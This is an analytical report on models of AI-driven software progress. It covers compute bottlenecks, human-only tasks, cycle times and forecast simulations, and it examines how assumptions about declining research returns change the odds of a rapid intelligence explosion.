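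Kortum proposed a related effect in 1994 but left it for later work. He suggested that successful research creates general knowledge, which shifts the distribution of undiscovered techniques. For software, nobody has measured how far the reachable limit moves with each gain in capability.

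## What stops acceleration in models that have no ceiling?

Acceleration can end while software is still far from the best that the hardware allows. In some models with no ceiling, progress stops speeding up because research needs something that a growing AI workforce can't supply. This may be computing power for experiments, or people to do the work that AI can't yet do. Acceleration can also end because each round of improvement takes time.

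### Scarce compute for experiments

Better software runs more AI researchers on the same chips, but it doesn't add chips for their experiments. Whether this matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs with a standard formula from economics:

research effort = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

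K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements and ρ is negative. L^ρ then shrinks towards zero as L grows, so research effort can never exceed γ^(1/ρ) × K. With equal weights and σ at 0.8, adding labour alone can raise research effort to at most 16 times its starting level.

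Once effort stops growing, the only term left in the law of motion is the one for ideas getting harder to find, so progress slows. Progress could keep accelerating only if β were negative, meaning that improvements became easier as software got better. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any AI labour.

The limit on effort is remote, but r starts to fall long before research gets there. The labour share is the percentage by which effort rises when labour rises by 1%. Suppose it starts at 0.5, the penalty for duplicated work (λ) is 0.6 and β is 0.25. Then p is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and r is 1.2, as in Forethought's median case. As software improves, labour grows in proportion to S and

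labour share = 1 / (1 + (S/S0)^(1/σ − 1))

r = 0.6 × labour share / 0.25

Progress accelerates only while the labour share is above 0.417. At σ = 0.8 the share falls to that level after the 0.6 OOMs given earlier, and at σ = 0.91 after a 30-fold improvement in software, or 1.5 OOMs. The pace of progress peaks at only 3% above its starting level in the first case and 9% in the second.

For any starting returns r0, if the labour share starts at one half,

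OOMs of acceleration = log10(2 × r0 − 1) × σ / (1 − σ)

The table applies this formula. Higher values of r0 come from a lower β. The last row repeats the turning points for the case where the ceiling is 11 OOMs away and returns fall linearly.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | r0 = 1.2 | r0 = 2.4 | r0 = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 OOMs | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.91 | 1.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 |
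| 0.95 | 2.8 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| 1, with a ceiling 11 OOMs away | 1.8 | 6.4 | 7.9 |

In all three columns, scarce compute and the ceiling end acceleration at about the same point when σ is between 0.91 and 0.93. At lower σ, scarce compute ends it first. A real loop could face both limits at once. With both limits and σ at 0.91, acceleration lasts for 0.9 OOMs at r0 = 1.2 and 3.6 OOMs at r0 = 2.4, well short of what either limit allows alone.

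### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how much AI companies increase their compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. The increase is larger if companies can easily substitute compute for employees. They collected yearly data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, taking headcounts from the data provider PitchBook, wages from accounts and job postings, and compute prices from chip rental rates. Their main regressions have 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

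The first estimate is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, compute and labour would be strong substitutes, and r would rise during the loop. In the example above, r would rise from 1.2 to about 1.9 after one OOM and then approach 2.4.

For their second estimate, Whitfill and Wu replace compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training run. Better algorithms don't raise that number, because they make the experiments and the frontier model more efficient by the same proportion. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, so they read it as roughly zero, which means that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

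The contradiction arises because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier models grew so fast that a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. They appear to have been replacing labour with something cheaper if the price is measured per unit of compute, but spending more on something they couldn't do without if it is measured per frontier-sized experiment.

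The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of frontier experiments is constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so σ is estimated only from how headcount moved with prices at a given scale of training. That is weak evidence that labour is useless on its own.

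The first estimate has problems too. It falls to 1.49 if the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89 under a different method of pricing compute. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and would end acceleration after 1.2 OOMs at r0 = 1.2. However, its standard error is 0.10, so it isn't statistically distinguishable from 1.

Which version is closer to the truth depends largely on whether small experiments show what works at the frontier, a question Epoch AI treats as a crux.

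### Would it last even one order of magnitude?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the best-known case for a short acceleration in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used evidence from the rest of the economy, where labour and capital are often complements. A 2014 study of US manufacturing estimated σ at 0.7. They argued that a σ this low would end any software-only singularity after less than one OOM of efficiency gains.

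Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that he wasn't sure where the figure of one order of magnitude came from. He reconstructed the argument as a limit on research speed. With equal weights on labour and compute and σ at about 0.7, unlimited labour could make research at most six times as fast as today.

The formula for the turning point leads more directly to Erdil and Barnett's figure. At σ = 0.7, acceleration lasts for less than one OOM whenever r0 is below about 1.8, a range that includes Forethought's median. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of σ run from about 0.45 to 0.87, and every value in that range gives less than one OOM of acceleration at r0 = 1.2. So the claim follows from its premise unless returns start high. The dispute is over whether an elasticity from manufacturing applies to AI research.

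Davidson gives several reasons to doubt that limited compute would stop acceleration. Economists usually estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, from situations where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas the software loop would change it by many orders of magnitude. Long-run estimates also tend to be higher than short-run ones, perhaps because firms eventually invent production methods that suit the inputs they have, and fast AI workers might reorganise research in days or weeks. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers but not of making them smarter, and smarter workers could choose better experiments and stop unpromising ones early.

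Davidson's most direct objection is that researchers need experiments, and more efficient algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips. If that is right, both inputs grow with S and no fixed input causes a bottleneck. A sceptic could answer that only near-frontier experiments count. Davidson responds that the world can run fewer of these than it could a decade ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against σ being close to zero, but weaker evidence about whether σ is 0.8 or 1, since the number of researchers grew enormously over the same period and could have compensated for part of the shortage.

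Davidson also finds the implied speed limits implausibly low. He expects that unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up research at least tenfold and, less confidently, at least thirtyfold, so he thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. This estimate rests on his judgement and conversations with AI researchers, not on measurements.

Within that range, he expects that compute will do little to block the early stages of an explosion but will quite possibly stop it after a few OOMs. A thousandfold increase in labour speeds up research about 10 times at σ = 0.83, compared with 32 times at σ = 1. A hundred-thousandfold increase speeds it up about 20 times at σ = 0.83 and 316 times at σ = 1. These figures support his point about speed, but acceleration is easier to stop. With r0 = 1.2 and σ = 0.83, it ends after 0.7 OOMs.

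The distances in the table also depend on the date from which we measure the labour share. The table assumes that the share is one half when ASARA arrives, but Davidson's curves start from human researchers today, and Forethought expects ASARA to multiply labour by 900. If the share is one half today and falls as labour grows, that increase takes 3 OOMs off every distance in the table before the loop begins. At r0 = 1.2 there would be no acceleration unless σ were above 0.95, and at σ = 0.7 there would be none in any column. Erdil and Barnett's one OOM would then be an overestimate. ASARA itself would still speed up progress, but by less than Forethought assumes.

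Davidson estimated a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow by at least 5 orders of magnitude within a year without new hardware. He called the numbers very tentative and was unsure how much he and Epoch AI really disagreed.

### Tasks that only humans can do

The loops described so far begin with full automation. Tadepalli instead models research as a large set of tasks, of which AI can do a growing share but never all. The tasks are complements, so more code can't substitute for good judgement in a project that needs both.

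If L people do the remaining human tasks and AI labour is unlimited, research output is at most

L / (share of tasks only humans can do)^(1/(1 − σ))

Tadepalli sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.61. When AI can do half of the tasks, output is at most about 6 times what people could produce alone. The limit rises to about 370 times at 90% of tasks and about 130,000 times at 99%.

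That limit is why Tadepalli needs two returns. The efficiency return, which matches the usual r, measures how much extra AI labour research brings. The capability return measures how far research raises the limit by shrinking the human share of tasks:

efficiency return = λη/β

capability return = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

When the level of AI technology rises by 1%, AI labour per unit of compute rises by η% (efficiency) and the human share of tasks falls by μ% (capability). In the long run, whether progress accelerates depends on the smaller of η and μ. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress.

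To measure the capability return, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled human needs to do it, and an AI system's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half of the time. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the spread of lengths among METR's tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that was left for humans. He attributes 46% of the growth in the horizon to software and the rest to compute, and arrives at a capability return of 3.45.

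That is well above both 1 and his efficiency return of 1.07. When he varies all the inputs, the efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of them, but he says this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

The capability estimate depends on 96 tasks being representative of AI research, including its longest and most open-ended parts. If long tasks are as common as the low end of Tadepalli's range implies, the capability return drops to about 1.4. If tasks can't substitute for one another at all, it drops to about 1.3. If both are true, it drops to about 0.5, and the human tasks become the bottleneck.

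Tadepalli's elasticities are constant, so his returns have no turning point, but his equations can show how long acceleration would last if automation stalled. If AI could do 90% of tasks and never learned the rest, people would be fully occupied with the human tasks once AI labour reached nine times human labour. From that point, progress would accelerate for another 0.4, 1.7 or 2.1 OOMs at efficiency returns of 1.2, 2.4 and 3.6. If automation stalled at 99%, the distances would be 2.0, 3.4 and 3.8 OOMs, counted from the point where AI labour is 99 times human labour. At returns of 1.2, acceleration in the 99% case lasts slightly longer than it does under the 11-OOM physical ceiling. At 2.4 and 3.6, it ends several OOMs sooner than under the ceiling, provided the last 1% of tasks stays unautomated.

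### The time needed to go round the loop

Ord considers a different obstacle, the time needed to design and train an AI system and put it to work before it can help build its successor. He calls this the generation time. The usual equations leave it out because they treat improvement as continuous.

A finite-time singularity requires infinitely many cycles in a finite period, so the generation time, the length of each cycle, has to shrink toward zero fast enough to keep the total finite. If the first cycle takes a year and each one after it takes half as long as the one before, the total is two years. If the second takes half a year, the third a third of a year and the fourth a quarter, the total grows without limit, so there is no singularity. Ord proves that when cycles shrink fast enough, the size of each gain hardly matters, as long as the gains add up without limit. If the generation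 time has a minimum above zero, there is no singularity, however large the gain per cycle.

Such a minimum seems very likely. Ord's examples of feedback loops range from decades, for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines, to seconds, for changes to the software scaffold around a model. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system and would probably run out of gains unless the model itself changed.

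Growth could still be faster than exponential even after cycles reached their minimum length, if each cycle multiplied capability by a larger factor than the last. But Ord finds it plausible that each cycle would multiply capability by the same factor. Growth would then speed up as machines replaced human researchers, continue at a very fast exponential rate once cycles could get no shorter, and slow as software neared its limit.

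A minimum doubling time affects the point at which acceleration ends far more than it affects the eventual gain. Take the run with r0 = 2.4 and a ceiling 11 OOMs away, and suppose that no doubling can take less than a week. Acceleration ends after about 1.5 OOMs instead of 6.4. Software then doubles every week for months, until it has gained more than 9 OOMs and falling returns slow it below that pace. It reaches 9 OOMs on about day 220, compared with day 124 without the minimum. Scarce experiments or human tasks would instead make each further doubling take longer.

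### The AI Futures Model

Two detailed forecasting models include some of these obstacles. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, released the first, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, in December 2025. It describes three stages: AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researcher's taste, and finally improves itself without human help. Research taste means skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.

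Coding labour and experiment compute are complements in this model, so faster coding eventually stops helping. Taste works differently because it multiplies the value of every experiment. With hardware and coding held fixed,

growth rate of S = constant × S^(m − β)

where m is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. If m is above β, better taste alone makes progress accelerate, which the forecasters call a taste-only singularity. This is the ordinary condition for acceleration with m in place of p. It also shows how the model can avoid a compute bottleneck: AI systems extract more from the same experiments.

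With the parameter estimates of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the condition holds in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the last if only taste improves, which corresponds to an m/β of about 0.8. Superintelligence still follows automated coding within a year in 26% of the simulations and within three years in 43%. The model also includes growth in compute, which some of the fast cases depend on.

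The AI Futures Model does have an upper limit, since its last stage ends with AI approaching the "limits of intelligence". The limit applies to how good research taste can become, while software efficiency follows the usual law of motion without a ceiling. If taste stopped improving and hardware stayed fixed, software would keep getting better, but more and more slowly. Neither the 38% nor the 20% includes the limit. The forecasters say the limit usually slows the approach to superintelligence only somewhat.

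They report milestones and dates instead of a total gain in software efficiency. They define superintelligence as being ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. That definition can't be converted into orders of magnitude (OOMs) of software efficiency without further assumptions, so the total gain in the model can't be compared directly with a headroom of 11 OOMs.

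### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa built a stripped-down version with 8 parameters in place of the original's 33. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, has no research taste, no full automation and no software ceiling. Its central equation is

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The exponents α and ζ measure how much labour and compute, respectively, contribute to progress. AI does the automated tasks so fast that only the human ones take time. At 99% automation, researchers only have to do the other 1% of tasks, so effective labour is 100 times as large.

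The automated share of tasks rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Near the top of the curve, the human share falls in proportion to effective compute to the power −v. If hardware and human staff are fixed, growth is proportional to S^(αv − β), so software progress accelerates only if αv is larger than β. In the strictest case, where tasks can't substitute for one another and automated work is never the bottleneck, this is the same as requiring Tadepalli's capability return to be above 1.

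Kwa says that growth in his model can't be faster than exponential unless the inputs also grow faster than exponentially. The equation would allow it, but his parameter ranges rule it out because they put αv at no more than 0.23 and β at no less than 0.3. The ratio αv/β is therefore at most 0.78, and about 0.1 in the middle of the ranges. Tadepalli's estimate of the ratio under the same strict assumption is about 1.3. Much of the gap comes from how they account for past progress. Kwa attributes 65–88% of the combined contribution of labour and compute to compute, while Tadepalli leaves out experiment compute and attributes all the progress to labour.

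Software still improves a great deal, because the model starts with efficiency growing fivefold a year and both compute and human staff keep growing. In most simulations, software becomes between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035, a gain of 3 to 7 OOMs, though the note elsewhere gives 8 as the top of the range. These gains occur without any acceleration from software alone. A ceiling would matter even in a model with weak feedback, because the default limit in *GATE*, 4 OOMs above the efficiency of early 2025, would rule out most of the range.

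## How much does the assumed shape change the forecasts?

The turning points calculated so far use a single value for each input, but nobody knows the true values. Forethought accounts for this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with randomly drawn inputs and counts how often each outcome occurs. Its published results all assume that returns fall in a straight line. Assuming a different shape hardly changes the chance of moderately fast progress but greatly changes the chance of extremely fast progress.

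### The simulation

Each run draws four numbers.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress from ASARA | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Starting returns (r0) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Headroom | 6 OOMs | 11 | 16 |
| Labour elasticity (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The distributions are log-uniform, so r0 is as likely to fall between 0.4 and 1.2 as between 1.2 and 3.6. It is above 1 in 58% of runs, and in the other 42% progress slows from the first day. For headroom, each order of magnitude in the range is equally likely.

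At least 3 years' worth of AI progress fits into one year in 57% of Forethought's runs, and at least 10 years' worth in 18%. The chances of the same progress in four months are about 40% and 10%. Forethought rounds its headline results to one significant figure and calls the exact numbers "obviously not to be trusted", though it trusts the broad picture of progress several times faster than today's.

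### What counts as a year of progress

Forethought counts eight doublings of software in the simulation as a year of overall AI progress. Software has recently doubled four times a year, but that accounted for only half of AI progress, with the rest coming from more computing hardware. The simulation holds hardware fixed, so software must double eight times to produce a full year's progress.

Three years of overall progress equals 24 doublings. If software had supplied two thirds of recent progress, three years would take only 18 doublings, and the forecast from the same run would look more dramatic.

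If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows a thousandfold in three years and a millionfold in six. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Forethought, using rough guesses by Ryan Greenblatt, suggests six years of progress might turn 30,000 AI researchers as good as top human experts into 30 million much better ones that think four times as fast.

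Holding hardware fixed makes the forecast conservative. In the online discussion, Davidson estimated that continued growth in hardware would add half a year to a year to the progress made in one year. That would matter for a run that falls just short of three years of progress, but it would rarely be enough for one that falls well short of ten.

### Why three years and ten years behave differently

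Lukas Finnveden, a reader who tried the online version of the model, worked out where the two headline probabilities come from. Davidson replied that the analysis was correct.

Finnveden began with the case where r stays at exactly 1. Software progress must then be six times as fast as before to produce three years of overall progress in one year. The median speed-up is 8, and a little over half of the runs have an r0 above 1, so three years of progress in one year is somewhat more likely than not. The ceiling has little effect on this result because it is always at least six years away. The straight line starts lowering r immediately, but he found that this cuts the three-year probability by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

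For ten years he changed the treatment of the ceiling and left the other inputs alone.

| Treatment of the ceiling | Chance of at least 10 years of progress in one year |
|---|---|
| No ceiling | about 60% |
| r constant until the ceiling | 33% |
| r falls in a straight line (the published model) | about 18% |

With no ceiling, the result is roughly the chance that r0 is above 1, because any such run eventually reaches any speed. Adding a ceiling rules out the 40% of runs with less than ten years of headroom below it, whatever their returns. Multiplying the 60% chance that r0 is above 1 by the 60% of runs that remain gives 36%, close to the 33% from the tool. Finnveden suggested that the result drops further under a straight-line decline because a run then needs some margin, perhaps 11 years of headroom and an r0 of 1.5. Under Forethought's ranges, half of the runs have that much headroom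 and 40% have an r0 that high, which gives 20%.

The figures below show how the forecasts differ by shape in one run with every input at its median. Like the other calculations in this section that have no named source, they were made for this reference. With eight doublings for each of the 11 years of headroom, the ceiling is 88 doublings away.

| Shape | Time to make 3 years of progress | Progress in the first year | Time to make 10 years of progress |
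|---|---|---|---|
| r constant until the ceiling | 6 months | 11 years (reaches the ceiling) | 10 months |
| Growth penalty | 7 months | 6.5 years | 17 months |
| Straight line | 7 months | 4.4 years | never, in practice |
| Early decline (cubic rule) | 15 months | 2.8 years | never, in practice |

If r falls in a straight line, it drops only from 1.2 to about 0.9 over three years of progress, and software is still improving slightly faster at the end than on the first day. The run takes about a month longer than it would with constant returns. After ten years of progress, 91% of the headroom is gone and r is about 0.1, so the same straight-line decline makes the target unreachable. For three years of progress, the shape matters only if returns decline early, which lengthens the median run from well under a year to just over a year.

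### The same forecast with other shapes

The assumed shape affects whether a run reaches ten years because it determines how high r0 has to be. With the speed-up at 8 and p at 0.3, if returns fall in a straight line, r0 has to be about 2.3 when the ceiling is 11 years away, 1.9 at 12 years and 1.5 at 16 years. If returns stay constant, an r0 between 1.05 and 1.16 is enough at any of these distances.

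Averaging such thresholds over the ranges for r0 and headroom gives about 18% for the straight line and 33% for constant returns. These match the published result and Finnveden's figure, even though this calculation holds the speed-up and p at their medians. This agreement is some reason to trust the method for shapes that nobody has run through the tool.

The next table also gives the simpler probabilities that progress keeps accelerating for at least 3 and at least 6 OOMs of effective compute. These follow from the turning-point formulas and do not depend on the initial speed-up. One OOM here corresponds to one year of overall progress.

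| Shape | Accelerates for at least 3 OOMs | Accelerates for at least 6 OOMs | 10 years of progress in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| r constant until the ceiling | 58% | 58% | 33% |
| Late decline | 58% | 57% | 33% |
| Growth penalty | 54% | 45% | 30% |
| Straight line | 42% | 19% | 18% |
| Early decline (cubic rule) | 14% | 0% | 0% |

In the growth-penalty row, r0 is the ratio without the ceiling's effect. If r0 already includes that effect, all three figures in the row are somewhat higher.

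The first column differs from the 57% chance of three years of progress in one year because a run can reach that target without accelerating for long. A run with an initial speed-up of 20 would reach it even if progress slowed from the start. The difference between fast and accelerating progress also matters to Forethought's disagreement with Erdil and Barnett's figure of one OOM. Forethought predicts that the explosion will probably last for at least several OOMs. But under its own ranges and straight line, progress has a 54% chance of accelerating for more than one OOM and a 42% chance of accelerating for more than three. The prediction holds only if "last" includes the period after the turning point, when software is still improving quickly but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

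Comparisons with other forecasts also depend on the assumed shape. Forethought roughly estimates that the median path in the AI 2027 scenario amounts to ten years of progress in 13 months, and it gives about a 20% chance of faster progress. That 20% assumes that returns decline in a straight line. If returns were constant, the chance would probably be closer to a third, and the AI 2027 path would look much less extreme.

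The zeros in the last row are less certain than they look. Even with the most favourable values of r0 and headroom, the cubic rule would fall about half an OOM short of six OOMs of acceleration, but a milder early decline, such as a square instead of a cube, would sometimes reach six. The zero for ten years also assumes the median speed-up and p. A few runs with a very high speed-up and a low p might reach ten years, because a low p also makes the slowdown gentler. Finnveden found that changing only the initial speed-up moves the straight-line result by 5 to 10 points.

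### Moving the ceiling further away

Finnveden also questioned the 10-OOM cap on gains beyond human learning efficiency. Davidson reran the tool with a cap of 16 OOMs, which he considered reasonable but higher than he would choose. Adding the gains needed to match human learning efficiency puts the upper end of the full range at 22 OOMs.

The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed. The chance of ten years in one year rose from roughly 15% to roughly 25%, and the chance of more than 15 years in under four months rose from almost nothing to about 10%. The last chance rose because a run needs more than 15 years of headroom to make that much progress, and the original range for headroom stopped at 16 years.

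Over the same wider range, constant returns would give a little over a 40% chance of ten years of progress in one year. Widening the range therefore raises the straight-line and constant-returns forecasts by about the same amount, and most of the gap between them remains. The straight-line forecast with a more distant ceiling is still lower than the constant-returns forecast with the original ceiling.

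Davidson accepted that his simulation understates the uncertainty about the ceiling and that a much wider range of ceilings would put more weight on very dramatic explosions. The published probabilities average over thousands of possible ceilings but assume a single shape for how returns decline as efficiency approaches the ceiling.

### The shape enters twice

The straight line also helps determine r0. The median r0 of 1.2 comes from a series of adjustments to a measurement of today's software.

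| Adjustment | Change | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for training efficiency in computer vision | starting point | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable AI | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolding and other gains after training | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | cut by judgement | 3 |
| The scale of the hardware is fixed | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
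| Returns worsen before ASARA arrives | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The evidence behind these steps is uneven. Forethought based the doubling in the second row on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested about 2.5. It gave more weight to the experiments and settled on 2. The factor of 1.45 is a compromise, because techniques applied after training can make AI think faster but may run out quickly if the underlying model never improves.

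Forethought made only a small cut, from 4 to 3, although fixed hardware sounds like a severe handicap. One reason, which Davidson also gave when discussing compute bottlenecks, is that growth in computing power has not let researchers run more frontier-sized experiments. Another is that a shortage of experiments matters less for post-training methods.

As a check, Forethought also estimated r by counting only how many copies a chip can run, ignoring gains in capability. This estimate starts from the same 1.4. Converting from training compute to running compute lowers it to about 1, and techniques such as distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, raise it to between 1 and 2. Leaving out the speculative doubling for capability therefore doesn't clearly push r below 1.

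The last row also depends on the assumed shape. The cut of 0.5 assumes a straight-line decline over the 3 OOMs before ASARA, and another shape would give a different cut. The last column below follows Forethought in setting the bounds at one third of the median and three times the median.

| Shape | Median r0 when ASARA arrives | Chance that r0 is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| r constant, or late decline | 1.7 | 74% |
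| Growth penalty | 1.6 | 72% |
| Straight line | 1.2 | 58% |
| Early decline (cubic rule) | 0.6 | 25% |

A forecaster who believes that returns hold until the ceiling is near should therefore reject both the final adjustment and the later decline. With constant returns and a median r0 of 1.7, the probability of ten years of progress in one year is about 42%, compared with the 33% that Finnveden found by changing only what happens after ASARA.

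A forecaster who expects an early decline should start from a median r0 of about 0.6. Progress would then slow from the start in three quarters of runs. Even with the highest r0 and the most distant ceiling, progress would accelerate for only 2.7 OOMs, so the chance of 3 OOMs falls from 14% in the earlier table to zero.

These figures assume a ceiling 10 OOMs from today's software for each shape, and a more distant ceiling would reduce the early losses. But they show that comparisons holding r0 at 1.2 and varying only the later path understate how much the shape matters.

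### Retraining and a gradual build-up

Forethought tested two more realistic versions of the model, both with the straight line.

| Outcome | Basic model | With retraining | Gradual build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in one year | 56% | 57% | 59% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 17% | 19% | 32% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 41% | 48% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 14% | 24% |

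(The basic figures are a point below the 57% and 18% of the main run, a difference small enough to be random sampling.)

The retraining version accounts for the time it takes to train each new AI system. If software progress becomes twice as fast, training runs must take half as long, or they will slow progress down. Developers can shorten them by using some of their efficiency gains to speed up training rather than to increase capability. In a typical simulation where progress accelerates, its pace doubles after about five doublings of software efficiency, or about six when some of the gains go to shortening training.

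Accounting for retraining time slightly raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year, probably because it also changes how progress slows. Forethought applies its reasoning about retraining in reverse, so that when progress slows, developers can let training runs get longer and put the saved efficiency back into capability. In the equation, the exponent that sets the next doubling time, which was p(1/r − 1), is divided by 1 plus its own size. It can then never exceed 1, so a doubling can take at most twice as long as the one before it, however close the ceiling is. When r is 0.1 and p is 0.3, the next doubling takes 6.5 times as long in the basic model but only 1.7 times as long in the retraining version.

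The gradual version starts earlier, when AI adds only 10% to the pace of software progress. Over five years, as computing power rises about 4,000-fold, the boost grows to a maximum drawn from the same range of 2 to 32. Because the run includes the years before ASARA, Forethought removes the final adjustment to r0, which brings r0 back to a median of 1.7 with a range of 0.57 to 5.1. Forethought also adds 3 OOMs of headroom, for a range of 9 to 19 OOMs.

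This nearly doubles the chance of ten years of progress in one year. Forethought attributes the rise to the more aggressive inputs, and Davidson said in the discussion that the gradual version gives a slower takeoff if the inputs stay the same. Part of the difference comes from the mismatch noted earlier, since a single line starting from today's software puts r at about 1.3 instead of 1.2 when ASARA arrives. The ceiling is also at least ten years of progress from the starting point in 90% of runs instead of 60%, although some of that progress happens before ASARA arrives.

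## What evidence could show which shape is right?

Nobody has observed software approaching a ceiling in a fully automated research loop, so the evidence about r comes from past human research. It gives a rough level for r in several fields, but very little information about how r changes as software improves. Figures in this section without a named source are this report's own calculations.

### How researchers measure r

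The simplest way to estimate returns is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. The number of researchers publishing in the field doubled about every 13 months, so efficiency doubled about 1.45 times for each doubling in the number of researchers.

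Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method and show that it can be badly wrong. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. They converted its gains in playing strength into equivalent savings in computing time, which gave them 255 measurements between 2013 and 2024. They measured research input by the number of tests the project ran each day. Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing grew 23% a year, so the naive estimate of r is 2.4. When they fitted the law of motion to the whole series, allowing for random shocks and sudden jumps, they estimated r at 0.83. The naive method misleads when the labour elasticity p is small, and they estimated p at only 0.39.

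For each of four other fields, they had only one average rate of efficiency growth, and they measured research input by the number of people publishing papers. One growth rate can't determine the equation, so they started from a deliberately vague assumption, that r had a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37, and updated it using that rate.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
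|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 2013–2024 | about 1.5 years | 0.83 | 0.6–1.1 (from the standard error) |
| Image recognition | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.2–3.1 |

SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Erdil and colleagues derived the solvers' two-year doubling time by combining the usual two-year doubling time for chips with a one-sentence claim in another paper's abstract that algorithms have contributed at least as much progress as hardware.

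Forecasters disagree about which row to use. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same work, gives most weight to chess because its data are best, and the chess estimate is just below 1. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition more relevant to frontier AI, and Forethought starts from that row's 1.4 to reach a median r0 of 1.2. But the image-recognition figure measures training efficiency and the reinforcement-learning figure measures how much experience a system needs, so neither directly measures the supply of AI labour.

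### Newer estimates

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill repeated the exercise in 2025 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues, who use these results, report 90% intervals of 0.7 to 2.1 for image recognition, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies wholly above 1.

Ho and Whitfill also calculated r using OpenAI's research inputs. By their estimates, each year between 2022 and 2025 OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold, while training efficiency across the field grew threefold. If compute accounts for two thirds of research input, r comes out just under 1. This estimate has its own flaw, because OpenAI also benefits from research done elsewhere. With compute fixed, only labour, the other third, would keep growing, which would cut r to about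 0.3. The same cut would put all their other estimates below 1.

The growth rate of efficiency is uncertain. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Chan and colleagues use a more recent figure of 4.5 months. For the same growth in research input, changing the doubling time from 8 months to 4.5 would raise r by a factor of 1.8. They also report that the price of running a language model at a given capability level has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, though cheaper hardware explains part of the fall.

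### Why the same record fits several shapes

Suppose the efficiency ceiling for image recognition was 13 OOMs above the software of 2012. At one doubling every nine months, efficiency rose by about 4 OOMs over the next ten years. The table shows three paths for r that each produce exactly this gain from the same growth in researchers.

| Shape | r in 2012 | r in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant returns, or late decline | 1.45 | 1.45 |
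| Straight line | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Early decline (cubic rule) | 2.6 | 0.85 |

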